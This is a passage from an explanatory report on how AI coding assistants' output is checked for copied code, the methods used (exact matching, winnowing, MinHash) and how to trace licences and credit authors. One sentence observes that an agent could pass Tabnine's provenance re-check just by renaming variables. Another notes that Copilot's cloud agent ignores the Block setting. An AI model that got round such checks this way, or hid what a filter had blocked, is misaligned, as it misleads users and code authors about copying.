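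GitHub gives a similar example from professional code. Programs that use React, a popular library for building web pages, often contain this line:

```javascript
const root = ReactDOM.createRoot(document.getElementById('root'))
```

The conventional code for starting a React program appears word for word in thousands of files, under many different licences. At 62 characters without whitespace, it is too short to trigger the filter by itself, but a few more conventional lines would be enough. The licence shown with a match can also be wrong, and false alarms cause problems of their own, so a tool needs to do more than pass the log entry on to the user.

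### Exact matching

The simplest way to find copied code is to look for a long run of identical tokens, as GitHub did in its 2021 trial. Exact matching is fast, and a match is easy to explain because anyone can compare the two passages and see that they are the same.

Renaming a variable can also defeat a filter that looks for identical text. Suppose an assistant reproduces Ruiz's function but changes only the variable name `n` to `size`, to suit the user's file. The variable appears five times, so the change splits the 103 characters of matching text into six pieces, the longest of which has 34 characters. A filter that requires 150 identical characters, or even 50, would miss the copy, although a programmer would recognise it.

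Assistants routinely rename code in this way because they fit it to the names already in the file. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) treats renamed copies as a normal result of adapting code to a user's project, and describes a search system built to find them.

### Winnowing, step by step

*Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) introduced winnowing, the standard method for finding partial copies in a large collection. Universities use it, through a service called MOSS, to catch copied programming homework. Winnowing breaks the code into short overlapping pieces, turns each piece into a number and stores a small selection of the numbers as the document's fingerprints. Two documents that share a long enough passage are certain to share a fingerprint.

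One line of Ruiz's function, `n /= 1024`, is enough to show how it works.

1. Remove what shouldn't count, such as spaces. This leaves `n/=1024`.
2. Cut the text into overlapping pieces of *k* characters, called k-grams. With *k* = 3 the pieces are `n/=`, `/=1`, `=10`, `102` and `024`.
3. Compute a hash of each piece, which is a number that always comes out the same for the same text. Suppose the five hashes are 61, 24, 87, 35 and 52.
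4. Slide a window of *w* hashes along the list and keep the smallest number in each position. With *w* = 3 the windows are (61, 24, 87), (24, 87, 35) and (87, 35, 52), so the method keeps 24 and 35.

Now suppose an assistant has written `size /= 1024` in the user's file. The table reuses the made-up hashes for the pieces the two lines share.

| Text | Hashes | Smallest in each window | Fingerprints |
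|---|---|---|---|
| `n/=1024` | 61, 24, 87, 35, 52 | 24, 24, 35 | 24, 35 |
| `size/=1024` | 70, 19, 93, 48, 24, 87, 35, 52 | 19, 19, 24, 24, 24, 35 | 19, 24, 35 |

Both of the original fingerprints are still there after the renaming. Winnowing guarantees a shared fingerprint for any shared run of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters, which here is five, and the two lines share the six characters `/=1024`. A run of that length contains *w* consecutive k-grams, enough to fill a whole window. Both documents therefore contain the same window, and winnowing picks the same smallest number from it.

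Keeping only some of the hashes saves a lot of space. Two neighbouring windows cover *w* + 1 hashes, and on random data the second window adds a new fingerprint only if the smallest of those hashes is at one end or the other. The chance of that is 2/(*w* + 1). When Schleimer and colleagues fingerprinted 500,000 web pages with a window of 100, they kept 38.5 million of 1.94 billion hashes, about 2%, as the formula predicts. They also tried an older method, which keeps every hash divisible by 50. It stored about as many fingerprints but did not guarantee finding a match, and it left one stretch of nearly 30,000 characters, long enough to hold a whole source file, with no fingerprint.

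### Choosing the length of the pieces

Whether winnowing catches a renamed function depends mostly on the piece length, *k*. The web-page experiment used pieces of 50 characters and a window of 100, which guarantees detection of matches of 149 characters or more. This is almost exactly Copilot's threshold, though that may be a coincidence. With pieces that long, winnowing misses the renamed `human_size`, because its longest unchanged stretch is only 34 characters.

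Gurioli and colleagues used *k* = 5 and *w* = 4, which guarantees detection of any match at least eight characters long. All six unchanged stretches of Ruiz's function are at least that long, so each is certain to leave a fingerprint. But many five-character pieces are common. Any Python function containing the word `return`, for example, shares two of them with Ruiz's. Gurioli and colleagues therefore ignored hashes that appeared in more than 0.5% of documents and ranked the remaining candidates by how much their fingerprints overlapped.

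MOSS's developers found another way to match code whose variables have been renamed. Before cutting the text into pieces, a tool can replace every variable name with the same symbol, so that `n /= 1024` and `size /= 1024` both become `V/=1024`. Schleimer and colleagues had earlier used a cleverer technique that worked out which new name corresponded to which old one. They found that using one symbol for every variable, and making *k* one character longer, worked just as well.

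However, removing names also makes independently written code look more alike. Tools usually strip comments at this stage too, and comments can be the best evidence available, as they were with the Quake function. It makes sense to search with the simplified text and then compare the original text of any matches, including names and comments.

### MinHash and near-copies

MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s to find near-duplicate web pages, estimates how similar two documents are overall. It starts from the same k-grams. The similarity of two documents is the number of distinct pieces they share, divided by the number of distinct pieces in either:

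similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The two versions of Ruiz's line share four pieces out of nine, so their similarity is 4/9, or 44%. Computing this for every pair of files in a huge collection would take far too long. MinHash instead applies a few hundred hash functions to each document's pieces and stores only the smallest result from each function. For any one function, the piece with the smallest hash is equally likely to be any of the nine, and the two documents agree if it is one of the four they share. With 200 functions, they should agree on about 89. The share of functions on which they agree is therefore an estimate of their similarity, and each document needs only 200 stored numbers, however long it is.

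Renaming a variable can defeat an exact match, but it lowers the MinHash score only gradually, so a tool can treat 95% similarity differently from 50%. But MinHash compares whole documents, and an assistant typically copies one function out of a large file. If that function has a hundred distinct pieces and the file has ten thousand, their similarity can't exceed 1%, even if the function is a perfect copy. Schleimer and colleagues describe the same problem with an earlier method that kept a fixed number of the smallest hashes, where a paragraph might share no fingerprints with the book it came from. A tool that uses MinHash on code should split files into functions before indexing them.

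Winnowing is also hard to scale. Gurioli and colleagues note that the usual systems take longer in proportion to the size of the collection, which is impractical for the billions of files in a modern training set. They first use a small language model to turn each piece of code into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar code gets similar numbers. A database then quickly finds the 100 nearest candidates, and winnowing ranks them.

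The test used a collection of 100,000 snippets and replaced some of the frequently used words in each query with random strings. For fragments of 30 tokens, the system ranked the true source about as well as winnowing alone, and from 60 tokens upwards it did better by up to 5.4%. The result is encouraging, but the renaming was fairly light and the collection was tiny compared with GitHub. The approach also requires access to the model's training data, which few commercial vendors publish.

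### What text comparison misses

| Method | Variables renamed | Lines added or removed | Same behaviour, rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match of 150 characters | Usually misses it | Finds it if a long run survives | Misses it |
| Winnowing, short pieces | Finds it if enough text between the names survives | Usually finds it | Usually misses it |
| Winnowing, one symbol for all names | Finds it | Usually finds it | Usually misses it |
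| MinHash on single functions | Gives a lower score | Gives a lower score | Gives a low score |
| Running both functions | Finds it | Finds it if the behaviour hasn't changed | Finds it |

Researchers have known about the weakness in the first row for years. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) showed that Copilot's filter for verbatim copies let through memorised code that differed only slightly from the original. So when a filter reports no match, the output has no long passage identical to one in the index, but the code may still be copied.

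The last row of the table comes from the study by Meeus and colleagues. They had a coding agent write ten sets of inputs for each function, run the original and the model's version on all of them, and count the two as equivalent if at least 80% of the results agreed. They report that text comparison missed more than 90% of the functions that these tests flagged as memorised. The tests took two to five minutes per function, depending on the programming language, which is too slow for an assistant to run them as code is being typed. Asking a language model whether two functions were equivalent was a workable substitute, catching 68% of the equivalent functions and wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

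That 90% should alarm a company that wants to protect a secret trading algorithm, but it matters less for licence compliance, because copyright doesn't protect what a program does and a filter that flagged behaviour alone would raise false alarms. The renamed copies are the more serious gap, because an assistant could rename every variable in the parish newsletter function and still keep "a parcel, mind your back", along with all of Ruiz's cut-off points.

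### Other vendors' filters

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Tabnine also offer checks. AWS describes the check in its assistant, Amazon Q, in *Using code references*, and Google describes its own in *How Gemini Code Assist works*. Microsoft sells a "protected material" check that companies can add to AI products they build on its Azure service. Tabnine's *Provenance and Attribution*, written for business customers of a smaller assistant, gives the most technical detail.

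| Tool | What counts as a match | What it searches | What it does with matching code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | About 150 characters, including nearby code | Public GitHub repositories, refreshed every few months | Blocks it, or adds a code reference |
| Amazon Q | Code "similar" to public code | Publicly available code | Lists it in a reference log, or leaves it out |
| Gemini Code Assist | Direct quotation "at length" | Sources including web pages and open-source code | Cites the source, or withholds the code if the user changes a setting |
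| Azure | Close match with known code | GitHub code up to 6 April 2023 | Reports it to the customer's product |
| Tabnine | At least 150 characters over several lines | GitHub projects above a popularity threshold, updated about quarterly | Names the source, or removes code under non-permissive licences |

A matching service misses code that is newer than its index. GitHub offers its matching service to other toolmakers through Azure, but Microsoft warns that Azure's version won't detect code added to GitHub after April 2023. Ruiz published her function in 2024, so an assistant that relies on Azure's check can't find it. Tabnine's index might not include it either, since a small helper library is unlikely to be popular enough.

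Azure's check can also flag common beginners' code. Microsoft's sample submits a short Python script that moves a rectangle around a window with the arrow keys. The service reports protected material and lists five repositories, some of them plainly tutorials, with the licence given as "NOASSERTION". The matches probably come from five learners who followed the same lesson. "Protected" is a strong word for this result, and a product that blocks everything the service detects will block a good deal of beginners' code.

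AWS overstates its results in a different way, describing a code reference as information about the source that Amazon Q "used to generate a recommendation". A similarity check can't establish that Amazon Q used that source. Google is vaguer but more careful. According to Google's *Generative Code Assistance*, the company leaves licence compliance to users and tries to point them to a popular source when the same content appears in several places. The popular copy may not be the original.

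Tabnine says it checks code without sending it to Tabnine, which matters to companies that treat their code as confidential. A program on the customer's side hashes the generated code and tests the hashes against a Bloom filter, a compact summary of the index. The filter never rejects a hash that is in the index, but it sometimes passes one that isn't. Only the hashes that pass go to Tabnine's attribution service, which looks up the source.

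Defaults vary even within AWS. Amazon Q has code references on by default in most editors. Kiro's *Code references*, updated in August 2026, says they are off by default in Kiro, AWS's newer coding agent. The setting reads "Allow Kiro to generate code with references", which suggests that Kiro withholds matching code when the setting is off, but it could also mean that the code arrives without a reference. A team moving from Q to Kiro should check what turning the setting off does.

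For code outside GitHub, a developer can try a web search. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a Visual Studio Code extension that asks a language model to find web pages related to generated code, compares the pages' contents with the code, and suggests a possible licence. The extension also works on any code the developer selects, including code from another assistant. The paper notes that the extension's links are evidence of similarity but don't prove where the code came from.

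### Filters for agents

Filters built for single suggestions don't fully work with agents. Copilot's cloud agent, which completes tasks in the background, gained code references in February 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent highlights matching code in its session log and links to the original. But it does not apply the Block setting, so an organisation that has set Copilot to block matching code can still receive it from the cloud agent, and will find out only if somebody reads the log.

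GitHub's documentation on code references covers inline suggestions, Copilot Chat and the cloud agent. It doesn't separately mention agent mode inside the editor or Copilot's command-line tool, so teams that use either can't assume their Block setting applies there.

Tabnine's agent has a stricter check, `check_provenance`, which an administrator has to switch on. If a proposed change contains more than 150 matching characters of non-permissive code, Tabnine instructs the agent to rewrite that part, then runs the check again before the agent can apply the change. As with any text comparison, though, an agent could pass the second check by renaming a few variables, even with no intention of evading it, and the result might still be a copy in the legal sense.

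Tabnine's command-line tool removes non-permissive matches and prints a notice naming the licence and the repository. It lets permissive matches through and shows a line of attribution on the screen, but leaves that line out of the file to avoid cluttering the code with comments. The developer therefore knows about Ruiz, but somebody still has to add her copyright notice to the program before the company ships it.

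The current documentation for the particular product and plan is the place to check whether Claude Code, Codex or Cursor detects matches. The model's name isn't enough to tell, because the same model can run with a filter in one product and without one in another. Tabnine's check, for example, works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. A buyer should ask what the tool compares, how old its index is, whether the check covers code that the agent writes straight to disk, and who sees the result. GitHub's FizzBuzz prompt is a reasonable first test, but it's hard to interpret the result if the tool reports no match, because it might have blocked one and written something else without reporting it.

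Public indexes won't catch an agent that copies from a private library in the user's own project. To detect this, a tool could fingerprint each file as the agent reads it and check every edit against those fingerprints before saving. This is much easier than searching a public index because it involves only the files the agent opened during the session, rather than billions of files on GitHub.

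## Finding the source of a match and its licence

A duplicate-detection filter lists places where similar code exists. To give correct credit, an assistant has to know who wrote the code and on what terms they published it, and the list may not contain that information. Gurioli and colleagues are careful to acknowledge this limit in their own search system. It ranks files that the code may have come from, and an author's name can only come from the records attached to those files.

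### One function under several licences

In 2010 Andreas Lundblad, a Java programmer, answered a Stack Overflow question about how to print a byte count in readable form. His method, `humanReadableByteCount`, does the same job as Ana Ruiz's function but uses logarithms instead of a loop. Stack Overflow publishes answers under CC BY-SA, a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and requires anyone who publishes an adaptation to use the same licence or a compatible one.

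Baltes and Diehl (2018), in *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, found the method in 448 distinct Java files on GitHub, only 97 of which linked to the Stack Overflow discussion. For the ten popular answers they traced this way, 31% of the repositories with copies were under Apache-2.0, 21% under MIT, 15% under GPL-3.0 and none under CC BY-SA.

Suppose an assistant writes Lundblad's method into a user's program and the filter returns three results. One of them, a copy in OpenJDK (the open-source version of Java), really existed. The other two are invented but typical.

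| Result | Repository's licence | What surrounds the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An Android app | Apache-2.0 | The app developer's copyright line |
| 2. An OpenJDK test file | GPL-2.0 | Oracle's copyright header |
| 3. A small file manager | MIT | A comment reading "based on", with a link to Lundblad's answer |

An assistant that picks the first result credits an app developer who didn't write the method and reports a licence the developer had no right to give. The user would wrongly conclude that they can put the method in a closed product as long as they keep the notice. If the assistant picks the second result, it credits Oracle. If it picks the most common licence among repositories with copies, it arrives at Apache-2.0 again.

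The comment in the third result leads to the right answer. Baltes and Diehl found one other published source, a post on Lundblad's blog, but it had no licence, so only the Stack Overflow answer gives permission. The notice should therefore name Lundblad, link to his answer and state CC BY-SA. Stack Overflow has used several versions of that licence, so the assistant should record the version shown on the answer.

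People make this mistake too. When Baltes raised the copy on OpenJDK's mailing list, a developer replied that "it's the same author, so I don't see a problem". Baltes (2016), in *CC BY-SA licensed code snippet in openjdk9 repository?*, pointed out that the person who added the method to OpenJDK hadn't written it. Lundblad (2019), in *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!*, recalls that a former colleague made a similar guess because Lundblad had worked on OpenJDK at Oracle. Lundblad joined Oracle after the code was added, and he hadn't contributed it. OpenJDK's bug report lists three test files that contained the method and includes a request to rewrite or remove it, even though it was "just a few lines of code". An Oracle engineer replaced it with a standard Java class.

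The developer's guess would have mattered if it had been right, because authors can release their own code again under different terms. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018) describes a developer of the charting library JFreeChart who posted his own LGPL code under a permissive BSD licence. An assistant that finds the same code under two licences can't assume this happened without evidence that the author made the second copy.

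A correct link also helps developers find later bug fixes. Lundblad's original method turns 999,999 bytes into "1000.0 kB" instead of "1.0 MB". He published a fix in 2019, but a developer whose copy has no link is unlikely to hear of it.

### From a list of places to a licence

An assistant with search tools can work through a list of matches in this order:

1. Read the code around each match for a pointer to an older copy. Baltes and Diehl examined 97 comments that linked to Stack Overflow answers. In 62 of them the developer had written something like "code from" or "adapted from", but 35 were bare links, so searching for the phrases alone would miss a third.
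2. Follow those pointers, then look for the earliest copy among the places that remain.
3. In the earliest copy, read the file's header first. If it gives no licence, check for a licence file in the same folder, then the repository's main licence file and its README.
4. Check whether the author offers a choice of licences.
5. Save a link to the exact version of the file, since the project may change its licence later.

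For the second step, the most useful public resource is Software Heritage, an archive of public source code from GitHub and many other sites. It stores each distinct file once and can list every place where that file has appeared, as *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) explains. The lookup only matches whole, identical files, so if somebody has pasted a function into a new file, the assistant must first search for the function to find the older file.

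Commit dates in the archive can be wrong. Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2019), in *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time*, dated about four billion files by the earliest commit (a saved change to a project) that contained each one. About 0.75% of the data carried the date 1 January 1970, the zero point of many computer clocks, and 0.1% had dates in the future. The likely cause is software that assigned false dates while moving projects from one version control system to another. An assistant can discard dates like these, but it can't tell from the date alone that a plausible one, such as a date in 2014, is wrong. The archive also logs its visits to each project. A visit is better evidence than a commit date, though it only proves that the code existed by the time of the visit.

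The earliest copy on GitHub, even if correctly dated, may come from a textbook, a mailing list or a site that has since closed, so an assistant should call it "the earliest copy found" unless other evidence confirms who wrote it.

An assistant should check a file's header before the repository's licence, because projects often contain other people's files. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) cites earlier research in which about half of the GitHub projects examined contained licences that the main licence didn't reflect. But a header is good evidence only in the original file. Many projects put the same header on every file they create, which is how Oracle's copyright line ended up above Lundblad's method.

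### Writing the licence down

Licence names are ambiguous. "BSD" could mean several texts, and "GPL" doesn't give a version. SPDX, the catalogue of standard licence texts, gives each licence a short identifier that people and software can read in the same way, and these identifiers can be combined.

| SPDX entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `MIT` | The MIT licence |
| `GPL-2.0-only` | Version 2 of the GPL and no other |
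| `GPL-2.0-or-later` | Version 2, or any later version the user prefers |
| `MIT OR Apache-2.0` | A dual licence: the user picks one |
| `MIT AND BSD-3-Clause` | Both licences apply |
| `NONE` | Somebody looked and concluded that there is no licence |
| `NOASSERTION` | Nobody has reached a conclusion |

An assistant that confuses `OR` with `AND` will misstate what the user has to do. Two licence files in a repository could mean either, and the README usually explains which. A repository marked `NOASSERTION`, which is easy to misread as "no licence", may well contain a licence that the software didn't recognise, so the repository is worth checking.

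SPDX also has tags for marking a passage inside a larger file. For Ruiz's function they look like this:

```python
# SPDX-SnippetBegin
# SPDX-SnippetCopyrightText: Copyright (c) 2024 Ana Ruiz
# SPDX-License-Identifier: MIT
def human_size(n):
    ...
# SPDX-SnippetEnd
```

Without the begin and end tags, a licence scanner might apply the identifier to the user's whole file. The identifier also doesn't replace the licence text. The MIT licence requires the full text, which the assistant can add to a licences folder or a file of third-party notices.

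### CodeGenLink

*CodeGenLink*, the Visual Studio Code extension that searches the web for generated code, automates part of this work. It keeps only pages whose code passes a similarity threshold set by the developer, then looks for a licence. For GitHub repositories, it checks GitHub's record of the licence first and then the licence file. For other sites, it uses a list of known site policies, which assigns CC BY-SA 4.0 to every Stack Overflow snippet, for example. If these checks fail, it scans the page for licence names.

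Its developers tested it on 201 Java and Python tasks. They knew from earlier work that a relevant link existed for 101 of these tasks.

| | First 101 tasks | Other 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Links proposed | 278 | 263 |
| Links judged "highly relevant" | 29 | 14 |
| Links with a licence found | 109 | 131 |
| Licences judged wrong | 6 | 11 |

Only 8% of the proposed links were highly relevant, so most of the extension's value comes from the comparison that follows the search. At its strictest setting, the extension's clone detector kept few links, but all of them were good. The developers couldn't measure how many true sources it missed, because nobody has a set of generated code with known origins.

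The licence lookup did well by comparison, with 17 errors in 240. Many of the errors came from pages where the licence covered the article but not the code. The extension found no licence for more than half of the links, often because they led to blogs and tutorials.

Those accuracy figures measure how well the extension identifies the licence of the page it found. That page may be a copy, and a user is likely to want the licence of the original. For the Android app in the Lundblad example, the extension would report Apache-2.0, which is the licence of the app's repository but not of the method. It also checks the repository's record first and has no step for reading file headers.

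### How copied code loses its licence

Most licences disappear because the terms are at the top of a file and people copy a function from the middle. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* traced 153 pieces of code in Stack Overflow answers to a collection of open-source Java projects, and the answers often lacked the licence information. The researchers then searched 130,719 GitHub projects for 214 snippets that had lost their licence. They found 7,112 copies, of which only 995 were under the same licence as the original. Some of those copies may have come straight from the original projects, since a text match can't show where code was copied from. Either way, a Stack Overflow answer isn't always the original source of the code in it.

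Jahanshahi and colleagues studied copying on a far larger scale, using World of Code, a research archive that covers nearly all public open-source projects. They treated the first project to commit a file as its creator and every later project with that file as a copier. Of the project pairs that shared at least ten files, 39.4% had a combination of licences that the researchers rated high risk. For this lenient count, they used the safest combination when a project had several licences.

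The figure does not measure the share of projects that break the law. In the largest high-risk group, 35 million of 82 million pairs, neither project had a licence. The researchers detected licences from files with "license" in the name or path, so they would have missed terms stated only in a README or a source header. Their evidence that ordinary tools miss copying is stronger. In a sample of 57,341 high-risk pairs, only 2.43% showed up as declared dependencies, which are what most compliance tools check.

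*Detecting Method Level License Conflicts in the Worldwide Software Ecosystem*, by Islam, Kaipa and Jansen, describes a tool that matches individual methods across repositories. The tool hashes each method in a way that renaming doesn't affect, looks for the same hash in other repositories, and checks the two repositories' licences against a compatibility table. It flagged more than 32,000 "candidate" violations in about 3,500 repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, Apache, Alibaba and Facebook.

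These are only candidates. The count includes cases where outsiders copied from these companies, and one copied file can produce dozens of entries. The tool also assumes that a repository's licence covers every method in it, which is doubtful if half of all projects have incomplete main licences. An assistant that used the same shortcut would make the same errors. This approach is a good way to find code that somebody should look at, but a poor basis for telling a user that they've broken a licence.

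### Permissive labels with no licence behind them

Developers who build AI products also reuse models and datasets, mostly from the hosting site Hugging Face, where the licence is usually a label on the page. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether datasets, models and GitHub applications labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause included the full licence text and a copyright notice.

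| | Number checked | Full licence text | Text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

The gap probably exists because GitHub users expect a licence file in the main folder, while Hugging Face users fill in a licence field. In the study, 907 applications depend on a popular language model that is labelled Apache-2.0 but has no full licence text. Their developers have no copy from the publisher to pass on, although they could add the standard text themselves. A missing copyright notice is harder to fix, because only the publisher knows what it should contain.

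Jewitt and colleagues then followed the few datasets and models that had both documents. The dataset's notice was kept in 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model trained on it (27.59%), and the model's notice was kept in 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application (5.75%). Of the 2,227 applications that used at least one properly documented dataset or model, 6.38% kept any of the notices.

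Attribution clearly gets lost, but the loss doesn't always breach a licence. Nobody has settled whether a trained model has to carry its datasets' notices. And the researchers identified applications by the code that loads a model, so some of them may download the model when they run and never distribute a copy. The results are most useful as a warning to assistants that rely on licence labels alone. An agent that adds a model to a project should open the model's files and tell the user if the licence text is missing.

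### When there is no licence

An assistant will often trace a match to a repository with no licence. "No licence restrictions" would be the wrong thing to tell the user, since by default the author keeps all rights. "Public domain" is wrong too, because that requires the author to give the rights up or the copyright to expire. A useful message states what the assistant checked and what follows:

> This function closely matches `sizes.py` in another developer's public repository. I found no licence in the file, its folder, the README or the main licence file. Unless the author has given permission somewhere else, you would need to ask before using the code in a product.

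If the assistant couldn't open the repository, it should say so, because a failed check isn't evidence that the licence is missing. It also shouldn't rely on the licence in somebody else's copy. If a stranger has put the same function in an MIT repository, the MIT label doesn't give the user the right to use it unless the stranger had the author's permission to license it that way. A short message to the author may solve the problem, as many people forget to add a licence.

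### Asking the model where the code came from

Asking the model for its source instead of searching can give a wrong answer, as the Quake function shows. Copilot produced a licence comment along with the code, but *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering* points out that the comment named a V. Petkov, who didn't write the function, and gave terms much weaker than the GPL's. A model generates a likely header in the same way as it generates likely code. If it learned a function from hundreds of copies with different names at the top, the most likely name may belong to someone who copied it. Tests of how accurately models name licences also give little reason to rely on their memory.

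A search can fail too, but it returns a file that the assistant can open, compare and date. It also works fairly well when there is enough code to search with. Gurioli and colleagues scored their system on a scale where 100% means that the true source always came first. The system scored 10.5% on fragments of seven tokens and 89.6% on fragments of 60, which is about six lines. OLMoTrace, a tool that looks for exact runs of text, scored only 44.3% at 60 tokens when the researchers had renamed some of the variables. Every fragment in these tests came from a file in the collection, but code that an assistant writes may have no source there.

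The model's memory can still help with the search. If it suggests that a function comes from Quake, the assistant can look in Quake's source code first and write the notice from the header there.

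## What developers expect from the assistant

When an assistant traces a match to Ana Ruiz, her wishes may differ from the user's. The user wants code that works and causes no trouble later. Ruiz may want her notice kept, or she may just be glad that somebody found the function useful. Developers in surveys broadly support credit in principle, but there is much less survey evidence about what they do when a match turns up in their own work.

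### A survey from early 2024

*Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 574 developers. The researchers emailed 30,659 people who had a public email address and had contributed to, copied, watched or starred any of 30 GitHub projects connected with AI code generation. The survey was open for six weeks from 21 January 2024, and fewer than 2% of recipients sent a usable response. Respondents came from 73 countries, with about 31% in the US. The researchers also interviewed seven of the respondents.

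The copyright questions went to the 554 respondents who were familiar with AI coding tools, 90% of whom used the tools in their own work.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a developer's code is copied, the developer should receive attribution | 70% | 18% | 11% |
| Using generative AI raises important copyright or licence issues | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| Workflows should take account of possible legal risks | 58% | 17% | 24% |
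| If a developer's code is copied, the developer should receive money | 35% | 31% | 34% |
| My own or my organisation's use creates possible legal risks (514 answers) | 24% | 22% | 54% |

Twice as many respondents supported credit as supported payment. But the statement about attribution doesn't mention AI, licences or the amount of code. A respondent could agree with it and still believe that assistants never really copy, or that seven ordinary lines don't need credit. Most of these developers evidently accept the principle behind attribution, but their answers don't show how many would want an assistant to put a copyright notice above a byte-formatting loop.

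Respondents were also much more worried about AI in general than about their own use of it, possibly because they thought legal action was unlikely, as five of the seven interviewees did. One said their organisation was too small for anyone to bother suing, another thought detection was too unlikely to worry about, and a third was talking about code that would never become public. The third gave a relevant reason, because most open-source conditions apply only when somebody distributes the software. The other two were estimating their chances of getting caught, which doesn't determine whether they had to include a notice.

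### Confident answers about ownership

Stalnaker and colleagues also asked who owns AI-written code, and let respondents pick several answers. The most common answer was nobody (44%), followed by the person who wrote the prompt or their employer (36%) and the people who wrote the training code (28%). Only 9% chose the company that made the model, fewer than the 10% who didn't know or had no opinion. Three quarters said they were confident or very confident in their answer. Only 12% of all respondents had any formal training in copyright law or the legal side of code generation, and some of those seem to have counted general training in AI.

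The most popular answer is close to the position the US Copyright Office took a year later, but it doesn't affect Ruiz's rights in a passage an assistant reproduces. A user who believes all output is in the public domain has no reason to look for her notice.

These answers shouldn't be judged on legal accuracy alone. The researchers say they wanted to know what developers thought the answer should be, so some respondents may have been stating a preference. Some of those who favoured the user also assumed that the user would correct and rework whatever the assistant wrote. That was reasonable in early 2024, when only three respondents mentioned using agents. In its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), Sonar, which sells code-analysis tools, found that 64% of the 1,149 developers it surveyed, all of whom had used AI at work, had at least tried agents by October 2025. Someone who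 hands a whole task to an agent may edit very little of the result.

### What users want

Stalnaker and colleagues conclude that developers expect tools to provide citations and to keep them from getting into legal trouble by accident. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The questionnaire had no question on whether respondents would choose a citation, a warning or a block. Eight people brought up licence terms in their own words, and their suggestions ranged from a citation beside the generated code to a list of links to all the training data. A citation would help a user comply with a licence, while a list of several billion files would be almost useless for that.

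At least two respondents put the responsibility on the tool. One wrote, "Tools should not be producing code which could get a developer in trouble." *Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025), which draws on workshops for people who write research software, instead leaves it to the user to check that generated code doesn't infringe anyone's rights. Checking is sound advice for users, who may well carry the legal risk, but leaving it to them works badly when the code is memorised, because they have never seen the original and often can't tell from the output that there is one.

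Two interviewees in the 2024 study checked code that an assistant had given them by searching for it on sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. One searched by hand because they had no proper tool, and the other pointed out that such a search can't find closed-source code. A third didn't worry about licences because the company's legal department had approved the tools, which made it "kind of their problem".

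The same interviewee could also see a case for not looking for the source of generated code. Lawyers at a previous job had advised against reading patents, since knowingly infringing one can triple the damages, and similar reasoning might apply here. A user who thinks this way may see a code reference as a liability. The worry has some basis, because US copyright law allows higher damages for wilful infringement. But not knowing is no defence to infringement, and a court may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

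### What authors want

Stalnaker and colleagues also asked the same respondents how they would feel on learning that an AI tool was creating new code that resembled their own. About 41% would be pleased, 14% displeased and the rest neither. They were less favourable about a tool having trained on their code without permission, which would please 31% and displease 28%.

In their written comments, several respondents judged reuse by how much code was involved. One would be proud to see a few elements reused, but uncomfortable if someone put several whole files into a proprietary project. Another thought authors deserved attribution if a tool had copied "large swathes" of their code. A third compared licensing a single piece of code to claiming copyright in the individual strokes and colours of a painting.

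Some developers also cared whether the model was paid and whether the code was proprietary. One felt wronged if free code went into a paid model. Another, who had put MIT-licensed projects on GitHub, was happy for companies to train on them but felt differently about proprietary code.

These answers probably understate authors' objections. The researchers recruited people through AI coding projects, so authors who avoid AI tools were unlikely to be invited. The sample is therefore a poor guide to how many authors share the objections of the programmers who sued GitHub. Open-source projects can also state their wishes directly, through written rules on AI-generated code or, as Asahi Linux did, by changing their licence.

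How far the two groups' interests conflict depends on the licence and on how certain the match is. Suppose an assistant writes Ruiz's parish newsletter function into a company's closed-source app. If she published it under MIT, the company can easily add her notice, which gives her credit. If she chose the GPL, the company will probably want the assistant to leave the function out. That may suit Ruiz too, since the GPL is meant to keep her code out of closed products. An uncertain match is harder to handle, because Ruiz loses her credit if the assistant stays silent about a real copy, and the user loses time on every false alarm.

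### How often people credited Stack Overflow

Some respondents said the issue isn't new, because programmers have always copied from forums and from each other. They are right about the copying, and much of it goes uncredited. In a 2018 study of Stack Overflow code on GitHub, Baltes and Diehl estimated that at most a quarter of the copied snippets had the required credit. Almost half of the developers they surveyed admitted copying from Stack Overflow without credit, and about two thirds didn't know which licence applied.

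Compared with the 70% who endorsed attribution in 2024, these figures suggest that more developers support giving credit than actually do it. The two studies asked different people different questions, years apart, so comparing them can't show the exact size of the gap. Some developers probably omit credit because they don't know the licence terms, and an assistant could fix that by supplying the terms with the code.

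Developers' habit of copying code without credit is still a poor excuse for an assistant to do the same. Someone who copies an answer from Stack Overflow has the page open, with the author's name on it, and can go back to it later. When an assistant reproduces a function from memory, the user may never have seen the original page, so even a conscientious user can't give credit without help.

### Company policies on AI-written code

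In the 2024 survey, 445 respondents said their organisation allowed AI coding tools, at least in part. Of these, 19% knew of a process for documenting that use, 70% said there was none, and the rest weren't sure. Stalnaker and colleagues asked the 83 people who had a process what it recorded. The most common answers were the use of AI (59%), the prompt (43%) and the whole exchange with the tool (33%). Nobody mentioned recording the source or licence of matching code.

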